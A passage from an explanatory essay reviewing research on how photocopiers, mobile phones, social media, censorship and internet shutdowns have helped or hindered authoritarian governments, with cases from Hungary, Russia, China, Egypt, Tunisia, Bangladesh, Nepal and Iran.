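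The claim about businesses has the least support. The abstract of Muço and Fleck's February 2024 draft includes it, but the June 2024 thesis chapter mentions it only in passing and has no table of results for it. The study has circulated in these two versions, and neither is a journal article.

Former dissidents provide more direct evidence that copiers changed their work. Zsolt Enyedi, a political scientist who belonged to the opposition, recalls that by the time his group had built its own copying device, the first photocopied samizdat had appeared and home-made copying was pointless. The readership was still small. Takács reports that the last illegal issue of *Beszélő*, in 1989, had a print run of 8,000, and by then the state barely controlled the press.

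### Entertainment, copying and debt

If television calmed East Germans and copiers emboldened Hungarians, the reason may be that viewers could only watch Western programmes at home, while people with a photocopier could reproduce their own texts and pass them to others who might act on them.

Copiers also multiplied the outlets that the state had to watch, which is the danger to rulers in Edmond's model. The Hungarian state needed only a few trusted operators to read every page when there were a dozen copiers, but it would have needed hundreds of operators once there were more than 400.

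This explanation is plausible, but the studies cannot confirm it because they measured different things under different conditions. Kern and Hainmueller measured the opinions of young East Germans while their government still looked secure, and Muço and Fleck measured how Hungarians voted after their government had given way. The two media were also less different than they seem. West German television carried news that turned some viewers against the regime in 1989, and many Hungarian copiers were in libraries and universities, where people also used them for teaching and research.

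Both regimes collapsed in the same autumn. Czechoslovakia's also fell that November, although dissidents there had produced very few copies of samizdat. If television strengthened one government and copiers weakened another, neither effect made much difference to when they fell.

Soviet policy is a better explanation for the timing. Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956, but in the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev was reforming the Soviet Union and did not send troops to save its allies. An article from the Hoover Institution emphasises how much had already changed in Poland and Hungary before the Wall fell. Hungary began to dismantle the fence on its Austrian border in May 1989, and the Polish opposition won a partly free election in June. In *Building Democracy*, Bozóki describes how Hungary's old and new elites negotiated the transition. Much therefore depended on a small number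 of politicians.

Debt weakened both governments. In *Hungary's Socialist Project in Crisis*, Swain treats Hungary's large foreign debt as a central question about its crisis, and Bursztyn and Cantoni note that East Germany had borrowed heavily abroad to maintain living standards. Shultz was therefore right that economic weakness could force a Communist government to loosen its control of information, although Hungary's immediate problem was a shortage of money rather than of computers.

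The same shortage that led the government to admit Soros's foundation also pushed it towards political reform. The copiers would therefore have arrived shortly before the regime fell even if they had done nothing to bring it down.

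## Mobile phones, social media and protest

Mobile phones and social media make it easy for people to reply and to find one another, which West German television did not allow its viewers to do. Three studies of these technologies, in Africa, in Russia and across 116 countries, provide the best evidence that information technology can hurt the people in power. But they measure protests, votes and trust, and a government can face protests and lose both votes and trust without the country becoming a democracy.

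### Phones and recessions in Africa

Many Africans' first telephone was a mobile phone, because fixed lines hardly existed. Between 1998 and 2012, second-generation (2G) networks, which carried calls and text messages but very little internet, spread across most of the continent. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020), which shares its title with Diamond's essay, examined whether these networks led to more protest.

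Manacorda and Tesei combined detailed maps of mobile coverage with databases that record where and when news agencies reported protests. This let them compare small areas within the same country, so differences between countries in wealth or government could not explain the results. But operators tend to build networks in towns first, and towns also have more protests. The researchers therefore used lightning as a natural experiment. Lightning damages mobile equipment and makes service more expensive to provide, so coverage spread more slowly in areas with frequent strikes.

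Lightning did not predict protest before there were any mobile phones, which suggests that storms do not affect protest in other ways, such as by damaging crops.

Mobile coverage increased protest only during economic downturns. When a country's growth rate fell by one standard deviation, about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the protest database. The effect was larger in cities, in non-democratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media.

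Surveys that asked people whether they had taken part in a protest gave very similar results, which suggests that the effect isn't just due to news agencies hearing about more protests when witnesses have phones. The surveys also suggest that better information and better coordination each accounted for about half of the effect.

This pattern fits Granovetter's model, because a recession gives people a grievance and leaves them with less to lose, which lowers their thresholds.

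African governments could have blocked mobile phone networks, as Hungary once locked up its photocopiers. Manacorda and Tesei suggest that the governments accepted the political risk in return for the economic gains. This fits the dictator's dilemma, although rulers who licensed the first networks in the 1990s may not have foreseen the risk.

### The classmates of VK's founder

Text messages reach people one already knows, while a social network can also show users what strangers in their city are planning. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied how VK, the most popular network in Russia, affected the protests that followed the parliamentary election of December 2011. The protesters accused the government of fraud and gathered in many cities at once, which made it possible to compare cities with more VK users to cities with fewer.

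The study's natural experiment was the way VK first spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through an online university forum and approved each account himself, so the first users were mostly students who had been at the university with him. They brought in friends and relatives from their home towns. Because people join a network that their friends already use, these towns' early lead in VK use lasted for years.

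Two similar cities might each have sent ten students to the university, but one city's students were there with Durov, while the other's had left a few years earlier. Both cities would have ties to Saint Petersburg and a taste for elite education, but only the first would have gotten an early group of VK users. The study made this comparison across 625 cities by measuring how many students from each city belonged to Durov's age group, adjusting for the numbers in the groups just above and below it.

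In the original results, a 10 per cent increase in the number of VK users made a protest about 4.6 percentage points more likely and raised the number of protesters by 19 per cent. But only about 0.4 per cent of residents took part in cities that had protests, and 1,000 additional VK users produced roughly 50 additional protesters.

In their checks, Enikolopov and colleagues found that the number of VK users in a city in 2011 did not predict how the city had voted before VK existed, or whether it had seen protests in the late Soviet years, the late 1990s or 2005. They also repeated the first step of the analysis for more than 60 other universities. The home towns of Durov's contemporaries predicted VK use better than those of students at all but a few of these universities.

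Three years later, *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023) reported that the coordinates of 58 cities were wrong. The error had distorted two of the variables the analysis adjusted for, each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the two distances are almost perfectly correlated (0.98). When the analysis includes both, the link between Durov's classmates and VK use becomes too weak to support any estimate.

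They attributed this to two variables carrying nearly the same information, and replaced straight-line distances with driving distances. The table shows how their estimates changed. Each range covers four versions of the analysis.

| Effect of 10 per cent more VK users | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a protest, December 2011 | 4.5 to 4.8 points | 4.2 to 4.6 points |
| Number of protesters | 19 to 20 per cent | 17 to 19 per cent |
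| Vote for Dmitry Medvedev, 2008 | 1.2 to 1.6 points | 1.0 to 1.1 points |
| Vote for the ruling party, United Russia, 2011 | 2.0 to 2.6 points | 1.5 to 1.9 points |
| Vote for Vladimir Putin, 2012 | 1.1 to 1.6 points | 0.8 to 1.0 points |

The researchers chose driving distances after the obvious correction had failed, which is a reason for some caution. But using only one of the two straight-line distances, or their average, also gives a link close to the original one. Even with both corrected distances, cities that sent more students in Durov's years were more likely to have protests. The main doubt is how much of that difference to credit to VK.

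The size of the effect is also uncertain. The corrected estimate is compatible with an increase of 1.6 to about 12 percentage points in the chance of a protest. A simple comparison of cities that doesn't use Durov's classmates gives an effect about one-eighth as large. That comparison may understate the effect if the people keenest on VK were less inclined to protest. The larger estimate may also apply mainly to cities where Durov's classmates made a big difference to how VK spread.

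### More protest and more support for the government

The last three rows of the table are surprising. If VK had brought people onto the streets by turning them against the government, the government should have lost votes, but it seems to have gained some. The corrected voting results are weaker than the original ones. The results for the two presidential elections are barely statistically significant, the 2011 result depends on the version of the analysis, and the effects on the 2007 and 2016 parliamentary elections are unclear.

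A large opinion poll taken in the weeks before the 2011 election supports the same conclusion, and its results did not depend on votes being counted honestly. In the corrected analysis, a 10 per cent increase in VK users raised the share of people who intended to vote for United Russia by about 2.3 percentage points. It also raised the share who gave the government the highest rating, but not the share who gave it the lowest, so VK does not seem to have polarised opinion.

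Political posts on VK were on average neutral or favourable to the government, according to *Social media and protest participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023), a later summary of the research. VK thus seems to have slightly increased the number of government supporters while making it much easier for the government's remaining opponents to act together. In almost every city with a protest, activists had set up a VK group to share practical details.

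Other findings support coordination as the explanation. VK had a larger effect in big cities, where it is harder to organise a crowd by word of mouth. Protests were smaller in large cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook, even though both networks carried news of the fraud. VK use had no visible relationship with protest until about a quarter of a city's population had joined.

The poll cannot rule out persuasion altogether, because it ended before the election. VK may have changed people's minds in the few days afterwards, when evidence of fraud appeared.

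The protests did not stop Putin from returning to the presidency in 2012. Enikolopov and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply elsewhere, because the protests surprised the government, which had no time to prepare. Many governments have prepared since. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the average country's score for digital repression, which includes surveillance, censorship, shutdowns and disinformation, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025.

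### Mobile internet and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) networks, which spread in the late 2000s and the 2010s, were the first to let people browse the web freely and share videos from a phone. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) measured how the spread of 3G changed people's opinion of their rulers, using surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

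The study's main test was whether trust fell in each region when 3G arrived, which was possible because coverage reached some regions of a country years before others. In 452 regions, coverage jumped by an average of 76 percentage points within a single year. Approval of the government fell right after the jump and had shown no unusual trend before it. A second test used lightning damage to mobile networks, as Manacorda and Tesei did. It found an effect in the same direction but about two and a half times as large in poorer countries, which provide most of the lightning evidence.

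In the average region, 39 per cent of the population gained 3G coverage over the decade. This reduced the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent, and raised the share who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent. If the effect was proportional to coverage, going from no coverage to full coverage would have reduced confidence by about 6.4 points.

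2G coverage had no such effect and was, if anything, associated with higher approval. This is consistent with the African results, because a determined minority can organise a protest by text message even if most people's opinion of the government stays the same. 3G, by contrast, seems to have changed the majority's opinion.

The study also found no effect on life satisfaction or on confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet.

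The effect depended on what people could find online. Where governments censored the internet, 3G brought just as many people online but did not reduce approval. People in those countries might also have been more afraid to criticise the government to an interviewer, which would produce the same pattern. Among countries with an open internet, approval fell furthest where the government controlled newspapers and broadcasting, presumably because people there had more to learn from the internet.

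An autocrat who censors everything is therefore fairly safe from this effect, while an elected government with a free press loses some support. Governments that control television and newspapers but leave the internet uncensored are the most exposed. Many hybrid regimes have done this, including Malaysia's. Guriev and colleagues cite Miner (2015), who attributes the end of the Malaysian ruling coalition's long monopoly on power partly to fast internet.

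### The cost to elected governments

People with mobile internet were better at noticing real corruption. When a country had a corruption scandal, the belief that the government was corrupt rose more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. Guriev and colleagues found the same using the Panama Papers, a 2016 document leak that exposed the offshore companies of politicians and businesspeople around the world.

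3G tended to reduce approval of the government, whether the government was slightly or very corrupt. The exception was the eight countries with the fewest corruption incidents, including Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, where 3G increased approval, as we would expect if people simply learned the truth about a good government. But this group is small, and the effect disappears when the analysis adds the next six countries, the last of which is the United States.

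One possible reason is that people thought too highly of their governments when established media were their only source of news. Another is that social media rewards outrage, so users see the worst of any government and don't allow for the bias. The study could not measure how much of the effect came from false stories. It describes both a 2017 YouTube video that accused Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, of corruption and the false stories that spread on WhatsApp during Jair Bolsonaro's successful 2018 campaign for the Brazilian presidency.

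To see what happened to votes, the researchers turned to 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. In the average region, the share of people with 3G coverage rose from 37 to 90 per cent. They estimate that this had the following effects:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vote for the governing party | −4.7 |
| Vote for right-wing populists | +4.6 |
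| Vote for left-wing populists | +3.6 |
| Turnout | −2 |

Nonpopulist opposition parties and the Greens gained nothing. If voters had learned only that their government was performing badly, any opposition party should have benefited. The researchers suggest that mobile internet also helped anti-establishment politicians reach voters directly, but they did not test this.

These losses do not by themselves weaken democracy, since voters are supposed to remove governments they have learned to distrust. Populists in office also lost votes as 3G spread. Democracy is in danger when voters lose faith in all the parties that accept democratic rules and elect somebody who then weakens the courts or the press. The study shows that mobile internet can bring such politicians closer to power, but it does not examine what they did in office.

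### Crowds without organisations

Mass protests can bring down an autocrat whom voters cannot remove, and phones make such protests easier to organise. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that this ease has a drawback. Before the internet, people organising a large protest had to spend months raising money, finding transport, settling disputes and agreeing on who would speak for them. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents boycotted the city's segregated buses for more than a year from December 1955, and sustained the boycott by running a car pool for thousands of people every day. Through this kind of work, a movement's members learned to make decisions together before they faced a serious test.

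A movement that can use social media to fill a square within days may never acquire these skills. It can still attract attention and disrupt a city, but nobody has the authority to negotiate or to send people home when the government offers a concession, changes its tactics or waits, so the protesters repeat what worked the first time. Tufekci calls this a "tactical freeze" and saw it in the 2013 occupation of Istanbul's Gezi Park, where the protesters struggled to agree on who could speak for them.

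The argument also implies that a ruler can infer less from the size of a crowd. A march of 100,000 people used to be evidence of an organisation that could march again next month or win an election. If a popular post is now enough to gather that many people, the ruler has less reason to make concessions.

Granovetter's model describes how people join a crowd but not what they do next, and the studies of Africa and Russia counted protests without following their results. Tufekci's argument usefully addresses that gap, but it is hard to test. People may rely on social media because a government has already destroyed their unions and parties, in which case repression would explain both the weak organisation and the failure of their protests. Loosely organised crowds also existed before the smartphone. East Germans in 1989 had little organisation behind them and their government fell within weeks,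 although West Germany, a functioning democracy, was ready to absorb them.

### Egypt and Tunisia after 2011

The Arab uprisings began in Tunisia in December 2010, when Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Another vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, had done the same a few months earlier with no political effect. Guriev and colleagues point out that a smartphone video made Bouazizi's case famous, whereas presumably nobody had filmed Trimech. Two cases cannot prove that the video made the difference, but the contrast fits the researchers' wider finding about 3G.

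President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011 after 23 years in power. In Egypt, protesters who had organised partly through Facebook filled Cairo's Tahrir Square. President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February after 18 days of demonstrations. Both countries then held free elections.

Egypt's democracy lasted about a year. The young activists of Tahrir Square had helped to bring down an autocrat, but they had no party that could compete nationally. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that had been organising for more than eighty years, won the 2012 presidential election. In June 2013 enormous crowds demanded that Morsi resign. The protests gave the army an opportunity to overthrow him, which it did days later, and security forces killed hundreds of his supporters that August. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who led the coup, became president in 2014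 and won a third term in 2023.

Tunisia's democracy survived for a decade, and organisation helps to explain why. Its national trade union federation had hundreds of thousands of members and long experience of bargaining with the state. When the transition nearly collapsed in 2013, the federation and three other organisations brokered a settlement between the political parties, and parliament adopted a democratic constitution in 2014. The federation was not the only reason democracy survived, since Tunisia's army was also much smaller and less political than Egypt's.

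Tunisians then lost patience with their elected politicians. In 2019 they chose as president Kais Saied, a law professor with no party who campaigned against the political class. Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, and many people celebrated in the streets. He later replaced the constitution with one that gave the president far more power. He won a second term in 2024 with about 90 per cent of the vote, after the authorities jailed or excluded most serious rivals.

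High unemployment and repeated changes of government would probably have damaged Tunisians' trust in their elected governments even without an open internet. Saied's rise therefore may not be an example of the effect that Guriev and colleagues measured, in which an open internet reduces trust in governments, including elected ones.

### Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025

More recent uprisings have had better results so far. In July 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a rule that reserved 30 per cent of government jobs for the families of veterans of the war of independence. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina had governed since 2009, and the main opposition party had boycotted the election that January. Security forces fired on the students, which turned the dispute over jobs into a national revolt. The United Nations human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died.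 Hasina fled to India on 5 August, after the army proved unwilling to keep shooting.

An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus ran the country until the election of February 2026. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, one of the two parties that had dominated politics for decades, won more than two-thirds of the seats, and its leader, Tarique Rahman, became prime minister. The students' own party won only a handful of seats. This roughly fits Tufekci's argument, since the people who had brought down the government lacked the local branches, money and candidates to replace it.

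The election was much more competitive than those under Hasina, but people could not vote for her party, the Awami League, because the interim government had banned its activities. It is too early to tell whether Bangladesh has become a stable democracy or has replaced one dominant party with another.

Nepal's uprising was even faster. In early September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because their owners had not registered with the authorities. Young people were already angry about videos of politicians' children living in luxury, and millions of Nepalis depended on the platforms to talk to relatives working abroad. The ban gave people with different complaints the same grievance on the same day, and they all knew that others shared it.

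On 8 September police killed 19 protesters. The government lifted the ban that night, but by then the anger was about the killings. The next day crowds set fire to parliament, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. Feldstein and Joshi group Nepal with Bangladesh as countries where young people with smartphones, outraged by nepotism and self-dealing, brought down a leader.

The two cases differ sharply in that the protesters in Nepal brought down a democratic government, however corrupt they thought it was. Oli led a coalition in an elected parliament. Nepal's democracy survived because the country quickly held a new election. Activists debated possible leaders on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, and favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. Karki became interim prime minister within days and called an election for March 2026.

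The Rastriya Swatantra Party, which a television presenter had founded only in 2022, won that election by a wide margin, and the established parties lost heavily. Its candidate for prime minister, Balendra Shah, a rapper who had become mayor of Kathmandu, took office the same month.

This result fits Tufekci's argument less well, because a movement with hardly any formal leadership helped to replace a generation of politicians. But the protesters could vote for a party that already had members of parliament and a candidate with several years in office. Bangladesh's students formed their party only after the revolt and had about a year to prepare.

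### Hungary's election of 2026

In Hungary, new communication channels helped to remove a government without a revolt. Viktor Orbán had been prime minister since 2010 and had turned the country into a hybrid regime. His party, Fidesz, had changed the electoral system to its advantage and controlled public broadcasting, and its allies owned hundreds of other media outlets, but the internet remained open. Among the countries Guriev and colleagues studied, new information hurt governments most where traditional media were controlled and the internet was free.

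Orbán's eventual challenger, Péter Magyar, was an insider who had held posts at state-owned companies and had been married to Orbán's justice minister. In February 2024, after the president pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse, Magyar gave an interview about government corruption to Partizán, an independent YouTube channel. The interview drew more than two million views in a country of fewer than ten million people. A year later, investigative journalists released a documentary on YouTube about the wealth of Orbán's family, and it drew an audience of similar size.

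Magyar's party, Tisza, won the election of April 2026 with more than two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded. Feldstein and Joshi attribute the result partly to the exposure of official corruption and to new channels outside the state-controlled media.

The Hungarian case does not isolate the effect of these channels from other causes. The economy had stagnated, prices had risen sharply, and the European Union was withholding billions of euros over concerns about the rule of law. Orbán had also won easily in 2018 and 2022, when YouTube was already available. One change by 2026 was that the opposition's message came from a former insider, who could persuade Fidesz voters whom the old opposition had never reached.

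Tisza also organised offline. Magyar spent two years touring small towns and villages, and supporters set up local groups across the country, which could recruit candidates and bring people to the polls. This was the slow organising work that Tufekci says networked movements skip. The election rules that Fidesz had written to favour the largest party then favoured Tisza and gave Magyar the same power to amend the constitution that Orbán had used to entrench himself.

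## Censorship and internet shutdowns

Orbán left Hungary's internet open, but autocracies with more control over their networks have tried to keep the internet's economic benefits while stopping people from using it to organise. China has gone furthest. Its government blocks many foreign sites with the Great Firewall, makes Chinese sites filter and delete what their users write, and has its own employees post in online discussions. Governments that cannot do this may have no option in a crisis but to cut off internet access.

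### What Chinese censors delete

Filters that look for banned words are easy to fool. Chinese users who wanted to mock the official policy of a "harmonious society" wrote "river crab", which sounds similar in Chinese. Sites therefore also employed censors to read posts and delete them. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, measured what these censors removed. During the first half of 2011 they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites before the censors reached them, then checked later which had disappeared. Including later rounds, they collected 11.4 million posts on 85 topics. About 13 per cent disappeared, usually within a day.

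To test whether the censors were removing criticism of the government or anything that could help a crowd to form, the researchers identified 87 sudden jumps in the number of posts on a topic and looked up the event behind each one. The share of posts deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points when the event was a protest or involved somebody who had organised one before, but did not rise when it was a new policy or ordinary news.

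Whether a post supported the government made no measurable difference to its chance of being deleted. In three cases of unrest or dissent, censors deleted about 80 per cent of both friendly and hostile posts. On three sensitive policy topics, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10 per cent of both. They left up a post that called a city government "shameless with greed", but deleted one that condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou and praised the compensation that officials paid for demolished homes. They even deleted a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which had set off panic buying after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which they removed all the time.

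This study could only follow posts that had already appeared, so it may have missed a lot of criticism that filters blocked beforehand. To address this, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*. They wrote 1,200 posts, opened accounts on 100 sites and randomly assigned the posts to accounts. Writing about a protest or similar event made censorship 20 to 40 percentage points more likely. Again, whether a post supported the government made no difference. Filters held back 40 per cent of the posts, and 63 per cent of those never appeared. But the filters were so crude that they stopped slightly more posts in favour of the government than against it, and human readers did most of the useful selection.

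China had well over a thousand social media sites, but the government made each one responsible for its users' posts and could fine it or close it. King and colleagues argue that this gave the state the economies of scale that protect a ruler in Edmond's model. They set up their own site and asked their software supplier how to comply with the rules. The supplier recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, which implies 50,000 to 75,000 censors at companies nationwide.

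Neither study measured arrests or how much people censored themselves out of fear, and someone whose post was left up could still lose their job. The evidence dates from 2011 to 2013, and China tightened its controls afterwards, so censors may well tolerate less criticism today.

### Changing the subject

Many journalists and academics believed that the Chinese government paid people 50 cents a post to argue with its critics online. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China with fewer than half a million people. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found 43,757 fabricated posts in these emails. Government offices produced more than 99 per cent of them, and the study found no evidence that anyone was paid 50 cents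 a post.

Almost none of the posts were arguments with other people. About 80 per cent were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary heroes. The posts also came in bursts. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, the office reported hundreds of new posts about subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to distract people from events that might lead to street protests.

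The timing only partly supports this. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, honoured the dead on Tomb Sweeping Day, and others marked party meetings and a new public holiday. The researchers point out that protests are more likely on such dates, but officials in any country might produce patriotic messages for these occasions. The study also did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

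Its best-known figure, 448 million fabricated posts a year, is extrapolated from this one district to the whole country. The calculation uses two numbers for internet users in the surrounding province, about 20 million in one step and 14.7 million in the next. Using either number throughout would give about 328 million posts. The study's estimate that one in 178 posts on commercial sites was fake seems to include fake posts on government sites. Counting only the 212 million fake posts it places on commercial sites, out of 80 billion posts in total, gives about one in 380. The finding about content is more reliable, because accounts that the researchers identified in other counties posted much the same kind of material.

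### One network for protesters and police

A government that leaves complaints online can learn from them about its own officials, which eases the ruler's information problem. *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017) examined posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. According to Stockholm University, the research found millions of posts about protests and even more that explicitly alleged corruption. The posts helped predict particular protests and which officials would later be charged with corruption.

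But the same posts spread protest. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, combined 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 with records of protests and strikes. They tested whether a protest or strike in one city made others more likely in the cities that shared the most Weibo traffic with it. Such cities probably also have similar industries and many personal ties, so unrest might spread between them without Weibo. The researchers therefore measured how far it had spread between the same cities before Weibo launched in August 2009, and attributed only the additional spread to Weibo.

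Because of Weibo, a protest in one city increased the chance of a protest elsewhere within two days by 34 per cent of its average level. For strikes, the increase was 21 per cent. Small effects on many pairs of cities can add up to a large wave. Just before Weibo, the biggest wave of protests in a single week affected cities with about 4 per cent of China's population. The researchers estimate that this share had risen to nearly 15 per cent by 2013, and that it would have been 6 per cent without Weibo.

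Some of this could be reporting bias if protests that appeared on Weibo were more likely to reach the foreign-based news site that supplied the protest data. The researchers report that their results hold when they account for this.

Hardly any of the posts said where or when to meet, because censors removed those that did. Most described what people were protesting about and expressed anger or sympathy. News that people elsewhere are protesting without being punished may be enough to bring others to what Granovetter calls their threshold for joining. Deleting the instructions may therefore not prevent protests, and if the government deleted the news as well, it would lose the information it gets from these posts.

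King and colleagues found that censors deleted most posts about protests, yet much news of protests survived on Weibo. The difference may be that their 2013 study covered blogs and discussion forums but not Weibo, where censors may have been more lenient. Fast reposting probably also helped the news spread. Of the reposts that Qin and colleagues could time, 28 per cent came within an hour of the original message, so many people could read a post before a censor deleted it.

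The Communist Party survived these waves, and it generally tolerates small protests about local problems. Qin and colleagues show that social media made large waves more likely, but they don't show that any of them threatened the government.

### Why few people climb the wall

Chinese internet users can get past the Great Firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. In the mid-2010s a VPN cost at most $25 a month, yet only about 3 per cent of users regularly paid for one. Either the price and the risk put people off, or they had little interest in the content the firewall blocked.

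Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with university students in Beijing. Starting in 2015, they gave some students free, uncensored internet access for 18 months. For the first four months, they also used newsletters and quizzes with small cash prizes to encourage some of these students to read foreign news. The paper's draft (Chen and Yang, 2018) puts the number of students at 1,800, while Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, puts it at about 1,400.

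Free access alone had little effect. Nearly half of the students who received it never used it, and fewer than 5 per cent used it to read foreign news. Students who were also encouraged to read foreign news went from spending almost no time on the Chinese-language site of *The New York Times* to spending 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the prizes ended, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. This suggests that they had underestimated how useful the news would be. If fear had kept them away, a few quizzes would probably not have made a lasting difference.

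Reading the news also changed what they knew and thought. Compared with students who had no access, the newly exposed students were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about events such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong. Their trust in the Chinese government was 21.3 per cent lower, and they rated its political performance 1.31 points lower on a ten-point scale. They were also 64 per cent more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad but no more likely to plan to protest, and critics who leave the country are less dangerous to the government than those who organise at home.

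Well-informed students passed some of what they learned to their roommates, who became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about the same event correctly. Chen and Yang's simple model of this spread suggests that censorship could survive even if many more students had free access. If every student had both free access and the encouragement, knowledge of censored events would spread to all of them. The model assumes that the government would not respond, which is unlikely if a whole generation of students began reading foreign newspapers.

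A government can provide that encouragement by accident. On 29 September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, China blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used posts tagged with a location in mainland China to study how Instagram users responded. According to Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, they found that 53 per cent of active users kept using Instagram, which now required a VPN. New Twitter accounts in China rose by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block, although Twitter had been unavailable there since 2009.

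These people wanted their photographs back, but the VPN also gave them access to everything else the firewall blocked. Some who had shown no interest in politics began to follow protests and activists. The students in Beijing had no such habit to protect when they received the same kind of tool, which may be why so many of them ignored it. This evidence comes from people who post their location, who are not typical users, but downloads of VPN apps and visits to blocked Wikipedia pages showed a similar jump. A crisis can have the same effect as a block. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people who went looking for news about the epidemic also came across unrelated sensitive material.

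Almost half of the users gave up after Instagram was blocked, so the block did not backfire completely. But it suggests that censors are safer if they block a foreign service before people come to depend on it. Nepal's government imposed its 2025 ban after people already depended on the services it blocked.

### Switching off the network

A government that cannot remove particular messages can stop all of them by shutting down the internet. This also stops businesses from working and makes it obvious to everyone that something serious is happening, and it may not keep the ruler in power. Egypt's government cut off almost the whole country for five days from 28 January 2011. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. Mubarak resigned two weeks after the shutdown began. Bangladesh shut down the internet on 18 July 2024, and Hasina fled less than three weeks later.

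Rulers rarely shut down the internet unless they are already in danger, so these cases do not prove that shutdowns fail. These rulers might have fallen sooner if they had left the internet on.

Shutdowns also deprive the police of information. The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied this trade-off in Syria, where the government controlled the network during a civil war. In *Repression Technology* (2020), Gohdes classified more than 60,000 records of killings by government forces as targeted or indiscriminate. A larger share of the killings were targeted where people had better internet access. This is what one would expect if the government used the internet to identify its opponents and resorted to indiscriminate violence when it could not.

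Gohdes's earlier article, *Pulling the Plug* (2015), found that government forces killed more people during nationwide blackouts, especially in areas where they were fighting rebels. Gohdes argues that blackouts supported military offensives by making it harder for the rebels to coordinate. Both results are correlations. The government may have left the internet on where its control was firm enough for it to choose its victims, and fighting may have destroyed the network in places the government was shelling anyway. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people are safe from the state as long as they are online.

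### Iran's blackouts

Iran has used shutdowns the most extensively in recent years. In November 2019, when higher fuel prices led to nationwide protests, the government cut almost all international internet traffic for about a week. Amnesty International counted more than 300 people killed by security forces. Another nationwide shutdown began on 8 January 2026, during protests in which security forces killed thousands.

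A much longer shutdown followed in wartime, from 28 February to 26 May, according to Digital Impact Lab (2026) in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*. Those dates make it 88 days long, the figure Amjadi (2026) also gives in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*. Internet traffic stayed below 1 per cent of its earlier level, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026), and was back to only 40 per cent of the year's high on the last day. Service was still not back to normal in late June, when Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, described slower connections and said that Instagram and TikTok were hard to reach even with a VPN.

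The economic damage is hard to measure, partly because war and sanctions were hurting Iranian businesses at the same time. *The Internet Blackout Did More Than Disconnect Iran* (Miller, 2026) describes lost jobs and investment in the digital economy, but it was written for a site that campaigns against the government. Iran had also spent years building a domestic network that can keep banks and official services running when foreign connections are down, so a shutdown costs the state less than it cost Egypt.

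The Islamic Republic was still in power in the autumn of 2026, but the blackouts may not be why. It also had security forces that were willing to keep shooting, while Hasina's eventually were not.

Satellite internet could make future shutdowns harder. Iranians have smuggled in terminals for Starlink, which does not use the country's cables. Digital Impact Lab reports that on 30 September Mohammad Hafez Hakami, Iran's deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. A power cut would stop hospitals and factories as well as protesters, so it would do much more damage than an internet shutdown.

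### Who can afford to be selective

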